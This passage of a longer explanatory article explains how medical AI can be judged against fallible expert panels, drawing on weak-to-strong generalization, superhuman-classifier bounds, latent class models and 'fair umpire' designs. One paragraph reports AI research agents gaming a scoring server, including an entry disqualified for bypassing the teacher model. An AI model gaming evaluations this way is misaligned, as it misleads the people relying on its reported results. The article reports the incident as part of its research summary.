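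Sampling also saves effort, because without it investigators would have to run the perfect test on about 1,450 specimens instead of 800 to get an equally precise estimate. In the embolism study, a careful review of 300 randomly chosen joint negatives would have been a useful start. If it had found no clots, the team could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the joint negatives contained one, and that shared misses would therefore lower the AI's sensitivity to no less than about 93.4%.

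Reviewers should receive the agreements and disagreements mixed together, without the original report or the AI's output. A reviewer who gets only disagreements knows that either the original report or the AI has already identified a clot on each scan. In a study like the one at Cedars-Sinai, someone could first rewrite both sets of recommendations in the same format to hide their source.

The FDA advises investigators to publish the original table unrevised and to list the results of any retests separately. Readers can then see how many labels the review changed and whether the changes favoured the AI or the panel, and can work out how the results would change if some of the reviewers' verdicts were wrong.

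The FDA also says that unbiased estimates require a true reference standard to decide the cases. A third radiologist rarely qualifies as one. Random sampling ensures that reviewers see the right mix of cases, but reviewers who make the same mistakes as the panel will side with it when the AI is right. Investigators then need a fair umpire, a source of evidence that may be imperfect but favors neither the AI nor the panel.

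## Can a model trained on experts' labels become better than those experts?

A panel's labels can't show that a model is better than the panel, but a model trained on those labels may still learn to make fewer mistakes than the panel does. Psychologists found this effect decades ago with a very simple kind of model.

### Formulas that imitated psychologists

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed 29 clinical psychologists' judgements of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched that person's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses.

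Of the 29 formulas, 25 predicted the hospital's diagnosis better than the psychologist each one imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest, 79% still outperformed their psychologist.

People get tired or distracted and may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. But a weighted sum also loses any valid judgement that depends on combinations of scores. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

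psychologist's correlation = *G*·*R*e·*R*s + *C*·√(1 − *R*e²)·√(1 − *R*s²)

formula's correlation = *G*·*R*e

Here *R*e is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis (average 0.46), and *R*s is how well the formula predicts the psychologist's ratings (average 0.77). *G* is the correlation between the formula and that best possible sum (average 0.68). *C* is the correlation between what weighted sums leave unexplained in the ratings and what they leave unexplained in the diagnoses (average 0.08). Switching to the formula therefore gains about 0.072 from consistency and loses about 0.045 of valid judgement, a net gain of about 0.03.

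The average rating of all 29 psychologists did better than either, with a correlation of 0.35, while a formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula could add little. The same limit applies to a model trained on the consensus of a large panel. A model trained on the labels of single clinicians, or of the two- and three-person panels common in medicine, has more random error to remove.

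The diagnoses themselves were clinicians' opinions. Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient samples as "uncontaminated", presumably meaning that the questionnaire had not influenced the diagnosis. The average formula beat the average psychologist in two of those samples but lost in the third, which was the largest. A 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, is a cleaner test because the experimenters set the right answers themselves. One trained volunteer's judgements correlated with those answers at 0.84, and a formula fitted to the judgements reached 0.89.

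### Why random errors cancel and shared errors don't

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, measured how random errors in training labels affect a neural network's accuracy. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits after changing some of the labels to a randomly chosen wrong digit, then tested it on correctly labelled images. It misread 1.01% of the test images when all its training labels were right, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

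Even in the last case, about 20% of the pictures of a 7 are labelled 7, and each of the other nine digits gets only about 9%. The network learns to answer 7 because that is still the most common label for pictures that look like a 7. It needs far more data to do so, since training on 60,000 of these labels worked about as well as training on 1,000 correct ones. If the labeller had written 1 for most of the 7s, the network would have learned to call them 1 too.

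Suppose clinicians answer a yes/no question about ten equally common kinds of scan. A model can tell the kinds apart and learns to give each kind the label clinicians gave it most often. In every row below, the clinicians are right on 80% of scans, and only the pattern of their errors changes.

| Clinicians' errors | Clinicians' accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a random 20% of every kind | 80% | 100% |
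| Wrong on every scan of two kinds, right on the rest | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong on 65% of one kind and 15% of the others | 80% | 90% |

Random errors hardly matter, even with few labels. With 25 labelled scans of the same kind, the wrong label would outnumber the right one only about once in 2,700 times. In the second row, no amount of data helps because the errors can't be detected from the labels. The third row is probably the most realistic. The model makes half as many mistakes as the experts overall, but it gets every scan of the hard kind wrong, while the experts get 35% of those right.

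A model can also learn one clinician's habitual mistakes if that clinician labels all the data. If many clinicians share the labeling, habitual mistakes that differ between them partly cancel out, but mistakes that most of them make remain.

Grades of retinal photographs contain both kinds of error. In the collections Guan and colleagues used, graders matched their own earlier grade for the same photograph 70.7% of the time and another grader's 55.4% of the time. The team trained a network to predict separately the grade each of 30 ophthalmologists would give, with one more output for all the remaining graders, and then combined the predictions. The usual approach was to train on the average grade.

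The network trained on the doctors' average grades was wrong on 23.83% of test photographs, using a five-step scale. Predicting each doctor's grades separately and averaging the predictions cut this to 21.86%, and giving more weight to some doctors cut it to 20.58%. Three retina specialists had agreed on the test grades through discussion, and the team removed those specialists' grades from the training data so that the network couldn't learn their grading habits.

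This shows that knowing who gave each label helps, but Guan and colleagues did not compare the network with the ophthalmologists on the test photographs. The weighting also favoured doctors whose predicted grades helped to match their colleagues' grades, so a doctor who was right when most colleagues were wrong would have lost influence.

Skill can be measured more reliably in chess. *Transcendence* (2024) trained models on the games of human players. The models outplayed those players when the models strongly favoured the move they rated most likely, which filters out one-off blunders. The paper presents this as evidence of "denoising of errors", not of new abstract reasoning.

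### A strong model with a weak teacher

Averaging is not the only way for a student to overtake its teacher. A model may already have the relevant knowledge from earlier training, so that the labels only have to show it what the task is. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI using a small model as the teacher and a large one as the student:

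1. Train the small model on true labels and measure its accuracy.
2. Use it to label new cases, then train the large model on those labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could have done.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

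The models came from the GPT-4 family and are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Student models nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. With the smallest teacher, PGR was about 0.25, but it rose to nearly 0.8 when the team also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from about 0 with the smallest teachers to over 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size. For predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, PGR was only about 0.1.

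These experiments show that a student can surpass its teacher, but calculating the PGR requires true labels, so a hospital that has only its clinicians' labels cannot use it. Burns and colleagues also point out that their students had already trained on human writing, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. An AI may have no such prior knowledge of a sign of disease that every radiologist overlooks.

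### When the student copies the teacher's mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that students copied many of their teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did.

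The team then compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. When the errors came from a weaker model that the student could easily imitate, the student barely improved on its teacher. When the errors were random, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In the most extreme test, the team added the teacher's answer to the text of every question, so the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the reward for confidence.

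Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of this for a simple class of students, which can represent some patterns and filter out all others. The student's squared error is the error it would make if every label were true, plus the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. The student therefore beats its teacher if the part of the teacher's error it filters out is larger than the error it would make with true labels.

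In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These figures would arise if the teacher's error had components of 4 and 1, and the student had an error of 2 when trained on true labels. If the student filters out the component of 4, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the component of 1, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its teacher's. The experts' accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how good their student will be.

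Other theoretical work examines why a student would fail to copy errors that it was trained to copy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: the student has more capacity than the teacher, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or a shorter training run. It adds a fourth explanation, that a student with too few examples cannot reproduce its teacher exactly. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed simplified networks in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* and found that the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Making the teacher's error ten times smaller would then make the student's a hundred times smaller, though under other conditions the student gains nothing.

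Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that in small image networks with plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can then get worse if training continues. Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in much larger models.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies errors concentrated in one group of cases, as in the third row of the table above. The teachers learned from data in which one group was rare, and could rely on cues that mislead in that group. Retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident consistently improved its performance on the paper's benchmarks. This seems less promising for a mistake that nearly all the experts make, because the student may be confident about that too.

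The best teacher for a student model may also be one whose knowledge differs from the student's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. According to Li and Cai's summary, the student's gain depended on both how accurate the two models were and how well they complemented each other.

### Choosing which labels to trust

A student would copy fewer mistakes if someone removed the wrong labels first. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a teacher model's internal activity whether each of its labels was correct. They then trained the student on the labels that scored highest. With a teacher that was right on 52.6% of multiple-choice questions, their largest student got these results:

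| Student's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen teacher labels | 86.0% |
| The most trusted teacher labels | 87.1% |
| True labels | 87.0% |

The filtered labels worked as well as true ones. But the student was far better than its teacher before it was trained on any labels, so it probably learned little about the subject from them. The filter also had to be trained on true labels for a related set of questions, and it worked less well when the type of task changed. A hospital could try something similar with clinicians, using biopsy-confirmed cases to learn whose labels to trust on which scans.

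In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better training methods. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 at predicting which chat replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also achieved 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

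The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored each one against true labels, and they sometimes used this freedom to game the test. On the mathematics task, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer to each problem, and Anthropic disqualified the entry. Even the legitimate methods were selected using true labels, which a team does not have if it has only a panel's opinions.

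Li and Cai prove that unlabelled cases cannot make up for this. They construct two possible worlds in which the cases, the teachers' answers and the resulting students are identical, and only the truth differs. A student that learns from the first teacher is better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. However much unlabelled data researchers collect, any method of telling which world they are in will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Comparing the teachers doesn't help either, because it can't reveal the error they have in common. A limited number of true labels can show whether the student is better than the teacher, and Li and Cai show that fewer are needed when researchers know how the teachers learned to give their answers.

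## Can a model be proved better than its human markers when the truth is unknown?

Without true labels, nobody can prove that an AI is more accurate than the people who marked it unless they assume something about how their errors overlap. Li and Cai's two worlds show why, since the answers are the same in both but the truths differ. Some assumptions are easier to accept than others, and in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) found two under which ordinary labels are enough to show that an AI is better than the average reader.

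### A ceiling for the readers and a floor for the AI

The method calculates the highest true accuracy the average reader could have and the lowest true accuracy the AI could have. If the AI's minimum is above the average reader's maximum, the AI is more accurate.

The ceiling comes from how often readers agree with each other. Two readers agree on every case that both get right. Assume that when one reader is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Then both are right on at least the product of their accuracies, which is 64% of cases for two readers who are each right on 80%. They must agree at least that often. The same reasoning works backwards, from agreement to accuracy:

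average reader's true accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement)

The floor is the AI's agreement with the consensus label. On cases the panel gets right, matching the panel and being right are the same thing. On cases the panel gets wrong, the AI can match it only by giving the same wrong answer. Assume that on those cases the AI gives the right answer at least as often as the panel's wrong one. Matching the panel then never earns the AI more than being right would, so

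AI's true accuracy ≥ its agreement with the consensus label

In the running example, readers who are each right on 80% of cases agree with each other on 68%, so the ceiling is √0.68, or 82.5%. An AI whose errors are independent of the panel's needs a true accuracy of about 91% to score above that, even though anything over 80% would make it better than an individual reader. The required accuracy is higher because the ceiling is slightly above the readers' true accuracy and the panel's mistakes lower the AI's score.

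This ceiling can be too low for a small panel whose members differ in skill. Suppose two readers are always right and the third guesses. Their average pairwise agreement is 66.7%, which gives a ceiling of 81.6%, below their average accuracy of 83.3%. The theorem avoids this by averaging in each reader's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. With three readers, that raises the ceiling in the running example to 88.7%, and the AI would need a true accuracy of about 98.9% to pass. The two ceilings converge as the number of readers grows.

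An AI can pass the test without being better than the panel, because the ceiling applies to single readers and not to their vote. For example, an AI might be right on 85% of all cases, including half of those the panel gets wrong. It scores 85%, which passes the easier version of the test, and it is better than the average reader. But it is worse than the panel's vote, which is right on 89.6% of cases.

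### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on puzzles with known answers. Ten online workers picked the most common colour in each of 100 images containing 20 to 40 coloured objects, then did the same for shapes in another 100 images. The average worker was right on 83.6% of the colour puzzles and 54.2% of the shape puzzles. Both bounds held, and the better of two AI models passed once the panel had more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes.

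They then applied it to published results on two language tasks. In one, a model judges the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. In the other, called inference, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models are from 2020 or earlier and long out of date, but their results show how the test works.

| | Annotators per item | Easier ceiling | Stricter ceiling | Best model's score |
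|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two grades | 3 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment, five grades | 3 | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Inference | 5 | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The best models passed on two of the three tasks. The best model failed on the five-grade task, but it was not necessarily worse than the annotators. When the consensus is unreliable, a low score against it gives a low minimum for the model's accuracy, and the true accuracy could be much higher.

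Observed agreement also varies by chance. With *N* cases, the probability that it exceeds the true rate by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*Nt*²). Xu and colleagues split the gap between floor and ceiling into two allowances, one for each, and subtract both probabilities from 1 to get a confidence score. With the easier ceiling, the best inference model scored 99.99% on 10,000 items. The best two-grade sentiment model had nearly as large a lead but scored only 62% on 1,821 items.

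Medical test sets are usually smaller. In the running example, even a perfect AI would need a little over 900 cases to reach 95% confidence with the easier ceiling, more than twice the 420 X-rays used to test CheXNet.

### Is the AI right when the panel is wrong?

The assumption about the readers is the safer of the two. Readers usually find the same cases hard, and if they share mistakes, they agree more, which raises the ceiling and makes the test harder to pass. The assumption fails if readers have complementary strengths. The three readers in the running example agree unanimously on 52% of cases and split on the rest. They could show this same pattern if no two of them made a mistake on the same case, and their average accuracy would then be 84%, above the easier ceiling.

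The assumption about the AI is much more doubtful. For a yes/no question, the AI must be right on at least half of the cases the panel gets wrong. With three or more possible answers, it only has to choose the right answer at least as often as the panel's wrong one. Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild because random guessing satisfies it, but a model that has learned the panel's habits can do worse than guessing on these cases.

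An example in the paper's appendix shows why this matters. One labeller, who can stand for the panel, is right on 70% of cases. The AI is right on 80% of the cases the panel gets right and 60% of the cases the panel gets wrong. Its true accuracy is 74% and its agreement with the panel is 68%, so agreement is a valid floor for accuracy. If the AI were right on only 40% of the cases the panel gets wrong, its true accuracy would be 68% and its agreement 74%, so agreement would overstate its accuracy.

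An AI can therefore pass the test and still be worse than the average reader. In the running example, an AI that repeated all the panel's mistakes and made its own on another 17% of cases would score 83%, just above the easier ceiling, but its true accuracy would be 72.6%. The stricter ceiling reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, since a similar AI that scored 89% would be right on only 78.6% of cases.

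The puzzle experiment only weakly supports the assumption. When the workers' consensus was wrong, the AI models were right every time on colours. On shapes, the better model was right 89% of the time and the weaker one 58%. But these models were apparently trained on computer-generated images whose contents were known, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes. The language models were trained on labels from human annotators, as most medical AI is, and nobody could check whether the assumption held for them.

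In a chest X-ray study by Huh and colleagues, the published accuracies imply that the AI was right on about 58% of the images the seven-expert panel got wrong, so the assumption held narrowly. The student models that Burns and colleagues tested are less reassuring because they copied many of their teachers' errors.

### How three tests can reveal their own accuracy

Latent class models are potentially more informative because they estimate each test's accuracy instead of setting limits on it. They treat each patient's true state as an unobserved, or latent, variable and infer it from the pattern of results. Dawid and Skene used this approach in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates, and Hui and Walter published a version for diagnostic tests in 1980.

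The classic version assumes conditional independence, which means that the tests make errors independently of each other, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't.

Suppose two readers agree on 68% of cases, and an AI agrees with each of them on 74%. Assume also that each of the three is equally accurate on diseased and healthy patients. Define a test's edge as twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect test has an edge of 1. If errors are independent, then for any two tests

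2 × agreement − 1 = first test's edge × second test's edge

1. For the two readers, the product of the edges is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36.
2. For the AI and either reader, it is 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48.
3. Multiplying the AI's two products and dividing by the readers' product leaves the square of the AI's edge: 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64.
4. The AI's edge is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%.
5. Each reader's edge is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, which is an accuracy of 80%.

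The calculation assumes that all three do better than chance but uses no true diagnoses. It could also show that an AI is better than a panel. A vote of three such readers would be right on 89.6% of cases, slightly less often than this AI.

Real tests usually have different sensitivities and specificities. Three tests then have six accuracy figures between them, and with the prevalence that makes seven unknowns. There are eight possible patterns of results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out the solution. For the first test it is

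sensitivity = *p*₁ + √(*c*₁₂·*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃) · √((1 − π) / π)

Here *p*₁ is the share of patients who test positive on the first test, and π is the prevalence, which comes from how the three results combine. The term *c*₁₂ is how much more often the first two tests are both positive than they would be if they were unrelated, and *c*₁₃ and *c*₂₃ are defined the same way for the other pairs. As in the simple case, the formula multiplies *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and divides by *c*₂₃.

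Two tests in one group of patients give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter solved this by using two groups with different prevalences, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) explains that this requires each test to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, and the tests' errors to be independent. The first assumption would be hard to defend for an AI tested in a hospital and a screening programme, because hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

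### Three hearing tests with a known answer

Pepe and Janes applied the method to three hearing tests given to 666 people. A gold standard had established who had a hearing impairment, so they could compare the estimates with the truth. The majority-vote estimates below follow from their estimates for the three tests.

| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 54% | 42% |
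| Test 1: sensitivity / specificity | 84% / 87% | 66% / 60% |
| Test 2: sensitivity / specificity | 76% / 87% | 63% / 64% |
| Test 3: sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 69% | 75% / 46% |
| Majority vote: sensitivity / specificity | 93% / 91% | 70% / 58% |

Every accuracy figure was too high, most by 14 points or more. The tests shared errors, and the method treats any agreement beyond chance as a sign that the tests have detected the disease. When all three tests were positive, the estimated probability of hearing impairment was 99%, but only 63% of those people had it.

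The investigators could not have detected the problem from the test results. With seven unknowns and seven numbers to fit, the latent class model reproduces the observed results exactly, whether or not errors are independent. Pepe and Janes concluded that nobody can endorse such results "as being scientific". They took a milder position in the later journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), where they asked researchers to justify their assumptions with a clear definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work.

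Defining the truth by a vote among the tests does not avoid the problem. Researchers used to evaluate new chlamydia tests by counting a person as infected if at least two of four comparison tests were positive, and FDA-approved package inserts included the resulting figures. *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) reports a series of simulations in which none of the method's 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity contained the true value.

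Shared errors can also reverse the ranking of an AI and its readers. Suppose the two readers are still each right on 80% of cases and make independent errors, but the AI is right on only 75% and is wrong on half of the cases each reader gets wrong. It then agrees with each reader on 75% of cases, and the calculation in the previous section puts its accuracy at 92%. The AI appears much better than either reader and better than a vote of three such readers, although it is worse than any one of them.

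### Can the data show which tests share errors?

Statisticians have extended latent class models to allow for shared errors, but the analyst has to specify which tests share them and how. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, the usual checks of model fit may not distinguish a right choice from a wrong one. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, making that distinction is typically very difficult even with ten tests, more than most studies could include.

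Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, measured how well the standard checks detect such departures. They simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same diseased patients, under 504 combinations of conditions. They then fitted a model that assumed independence and looked for evidence that the assumption was wrong.

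The checks flagged the pair of tests with shared errors only 10% to 12% of the time, and flagged the other two tests, which were independent, 50% to 65% of the time. This is probably because the fitted model treats the first pair's shared errors as signs of the disease, so it predicts less agreement between the other two tests than they show. The checks did detect that something was wrong in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the simulations.

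The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests, by a median of 9 points and sometimes by nearly 40. It also underestimated the specificity of the independent ones. If the dependent pair were an AI and the radiologists whose labels it learned from, and the independent tests were laboratory tests, the study would make the AI and the radiologists look better than they are and the laboratory tests look worse.

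Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (July 2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested models with an extra term for each pair of tests that might share errors. They based their simulations on real tests for HIV, tuberculosis in children, and two other infections. When they specified which pairs were dependent, the estimates were still variable but much better than those of a model that assumed independence.

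They also tried including a term for every possible pair of tests, with a statistical penalty that shrank the unnecessary terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when tests shared errors only among diseased patients or only among healthy ones. With more complex patterns, the calculations often failed to converge. An AI and a panel of radiologists probably have one of these more complex patterns, because they can share both misses and false alarms.

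One of the simulated patterns came from melioidosis, the infection that Lim and colleagues studied. Researchers expect antibody tests for it to share errors because the tests all depend on the patient's immune response. An estimate that relies on agreement among such tests deserves some caution.

Adding more AI models as extra tests is easy but unlikely to help if they learned from similar data. The seven language models in *Med-AR* agreed closely on what X-ray reports said, and a latent class model that assumed their errors were independent would estimate high accuracy from that agreement. A better third test would fail for different reasons from the AI and the panel, as a blood test might if both rely on a scan.

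Researchers can also add outside information. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe Bayesian versions of latent class analysis, which combine the test results with expert opinion or earlier studies of the tests' accuracy. This can make up for having too few tests. But if the expert opinion comes from the same specialty as the panel, it may contain the same mistakes.

### What a few true labels can do

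Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of true labels to check their assumptions, and Albert and Dodd give similar advice. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd found that also giving a gold-standard test to even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of shared errors.

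The number of true labels needed depends on the question. Suppose investigators obtain true labels for 100 random cases to check whether the AI is right on at least half of the panel's mistakes. In the running example, they would find only about ten mistakes. If the AI was right on seven of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 35% to 93%, so the true proportion could still be below half.

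Investigators can learn more from the same effort if they drop the assumption and compare the AI with the panel directly. The AI is better than the panel if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. An AI with a true accuracy of 95% and errors independent of the panel's would disagree with the panel on about 14% of cases and be right in 69% of those. With true labels for 60 randomly chosen disagreements, investigators would have about an 80% chance of showing that the AI is better.

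That is far fewer than the 900 cases a perfect AI would need to pass Xu and colleagues' test, and it supports a stronger claim, whether or not the AI and the panel share errors. But the labels would have to come from biopsies or outcomes, not from similar readers.

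## Who can judge between an AI and an expert panel?

Biopsies would settle many disputes between an AI and an expert panel, but they are often unavailable. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) argue in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* that much weaker evidence can be enough. They advise investigators to use a "fair umpire" to settle the cases on which the new test and the current standard disagree. The umpire can make mistakes, as long as it distinguishes diseased from healthy patients and favours neither test.

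Investigators can judge between an AI and an expert panel using another test, the patients' later health, their response to treatment, or their exposure to a known cause of the disease. For example, if an AI and a panel disagree about which chest X-rays show asbestosis, investigators could check which of the two more often picked out people who had worked with asbestos, provided that neither had information about the patients' jobs.

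### An umpire that is right 70% of the time

An umpire can identify the better of an AI and a panel even if it is less accurate than the AI on the patients they disagree about. Suppose they disagree about 400 of 4,000 patients, and the AI is right about 300 of them and the panel about the other 100. The AI's true accuracy is then five percentage points higher than the panel's. An umpire that is right 70% of the time, whichever side is right, will side with the AI on 210 of the 300 patients and, by mistake, on 30 of the other 100. It therefore favors the AI by 240 to 160, although the AI is right about 75% of these patients and the umpire about only 70%.

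The umpire's mistakes do shrink the AI's lead, from five points to two. Investigators who know that the umpire is right 70% of the time can undo this:

share the AI truly wins = (share the umpire gives it − 0.3) / 0.4 = (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 75%

If they don't know how accurate the umpire is, they can still trust the direction of the result, as long as the umpire is fair and better than chance. Fairness matters more than accuracy. In every row of this table, the umpire is right about 280 of the 400 patients:

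| Umpire | AI is right on | Panel is right on | Umpire backs the AI | Umpire backs the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 300 | 100 | 240 | 160 |
| Leans towards the panel | 300 | 100 | 180 | 220 |
| Fair | 120 | 280 | 168 | 232 |
| Leans towards the AI | 120 | 280 | 240 | 160 |

In the second row, the umpire always backs the panel when the panel is right, but backs the AI on only 60% of the cases the AI gets right. A senior radiologist with the same training as the panel might behave like this. In the last row, the umpire always backs the AI when the AI is right, but also backs it on 43% of the cases it gets wrong. That could happen if reviewers have seen the AI's output, as they had in the lung-clot study by Langius-Wiffen and colleagues. The first and last rows give the same result, although the AI is much better than the panel in one and much worse in the other. Collecting more cases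 would only make investigators more confident in the wrong answer.

Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* support the same conclusion. An imperfect reference standard usually had little effect on the estimated difference between two tests' sensitivity or specificity. The bias was strong only when the reference standard's errors were closely correlated with those of one test but not the other. Odds ratios were less reliable, even when errors were unrelated, so investigators should report differences in sensitivity and specificity instead.

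A study with a weak umpire needs more cases. In the running example, true labels for 60 disagreements gave about an 80% chance of showing that an AI with a true accuracy of 95% is better than the panel. With a fair umpire that is right 70% of the time, investigators would need about 350 disagreements for the same chance, and the AI and the panel would have to read about 2,400 cases to produce them.

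This method avoids the objection to discrepant analysis because investigators don't use the umpire's results to change labels and recalculate accuracy. A coin toss used as an umpire would split the disagreements evenly and show no winner. However, investigators learn only which test is better, not how sensitive or specific either one is.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* maintains this distinction. When the new test and an established one gave different results, an independent laboratory ran a third test on the specimen without knowing either result. The paper reports the third result separately and does not use it to change the main figures. But the specimens had been stored for longer by then, and if a faint infection had become undetectable, the third test would have agreed with whichever test had missed it.

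### Deaths as an umpire

An outcome can help show whether the AI or the panel is more accurate, even if most patients with the disease never experience it. Suppose the AI alone flags 200 patients and the panel alone flags another 200. Within five years, 20% of people with the disease die, compared with 4% of people without it. If 150 of the AI's patients and 50 of the panel's have the disease, about 32 of the AI's patients and 16 of the panel's will die in that time. The deaths can distinguish the two groups even though death is a poor way to diagnose any one patient, since most people with the disease survive.

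Because the groups are the same size, more disease among the patients the AI flagged means the AI is right in more of the disagreements. If it had flagged many more patients than the panel, investigators would also have to weigh the extra disease it found against its extra false alarms.

Evidence of this kind helped change the definition of a heart attack. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, and some patients had raised levels even though conventional tests had ruled out a heart attack. Those patients had a worse prognosis, which suggested that conventional tests were missing real damage.

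Bell, Semsarian and Doust (2020), in *Why We Might Not Need to Stress About Ruling Out Inducible Myocardial Ischemia*, applied the fair umpire to a newer use of troponin. Walter and colleagues had studied whether a sensitive troponin test could rule out a shortage of blood to the heart under stress in 1,896 patients with suspected stable angina. The reference standard was mostly experts' interpretation of heart scans, with results from inside the arteries for 405 patients. The test failed by that standard because no cut-off was safe enough.

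Bell and her co-authors then compared death rates, which differed more between the four troponin groups than between patients with and without a shortage of blood, as defined by the reference standard. They suggest that troponin may predict outcomes better than the reference standard, even though it failed to match that standard.

The comparison makes troponin look somewhat better than it should, because patients in the top and bottom quarters of any useful measure tend to differ more than two broad groups do. It also covers all the patients, not just those on whom the tests disagreed, and a test can predict death without detecting the problem doctors were looking for. Bell and her co-authors did identify one biased outcome in the data. Patients with abnormal scans were more likely to have a procedure to restore blood flow, but the doctors who performed it knew the scan results.

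Even a clear win leaves open whether the new test should become the reference standard. In the August 2026 review *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues looked for methods of deciding this. They screened 5,396 studies and included only 13, of which seven were about methods and six established a standard for a particular condition. They propose a possible workflow and call for formal guidance, which medicine still lacks.

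Five of the six applied studies combined several tests into a composite standard. That may be sensible, but a composite that includes the panel's opinion will be biased in the panel's favour.

### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Developers can also train an AI on something other than clinicians' labels. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends predicting outcomes or patients' own reports where possible, and gives a study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues (2021) as an example.

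The study used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Radiologists had graded each knee from 0 to 4 for visible damage, and patients had rated their pain on a 100-point scale. Pierson's team trained an AI to predict the pain rating from the X-ray, then tested it on 1,295 patients excluded from the training data. Its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Adding the grade to the AI's predictions did not explain significantly more of the variation.

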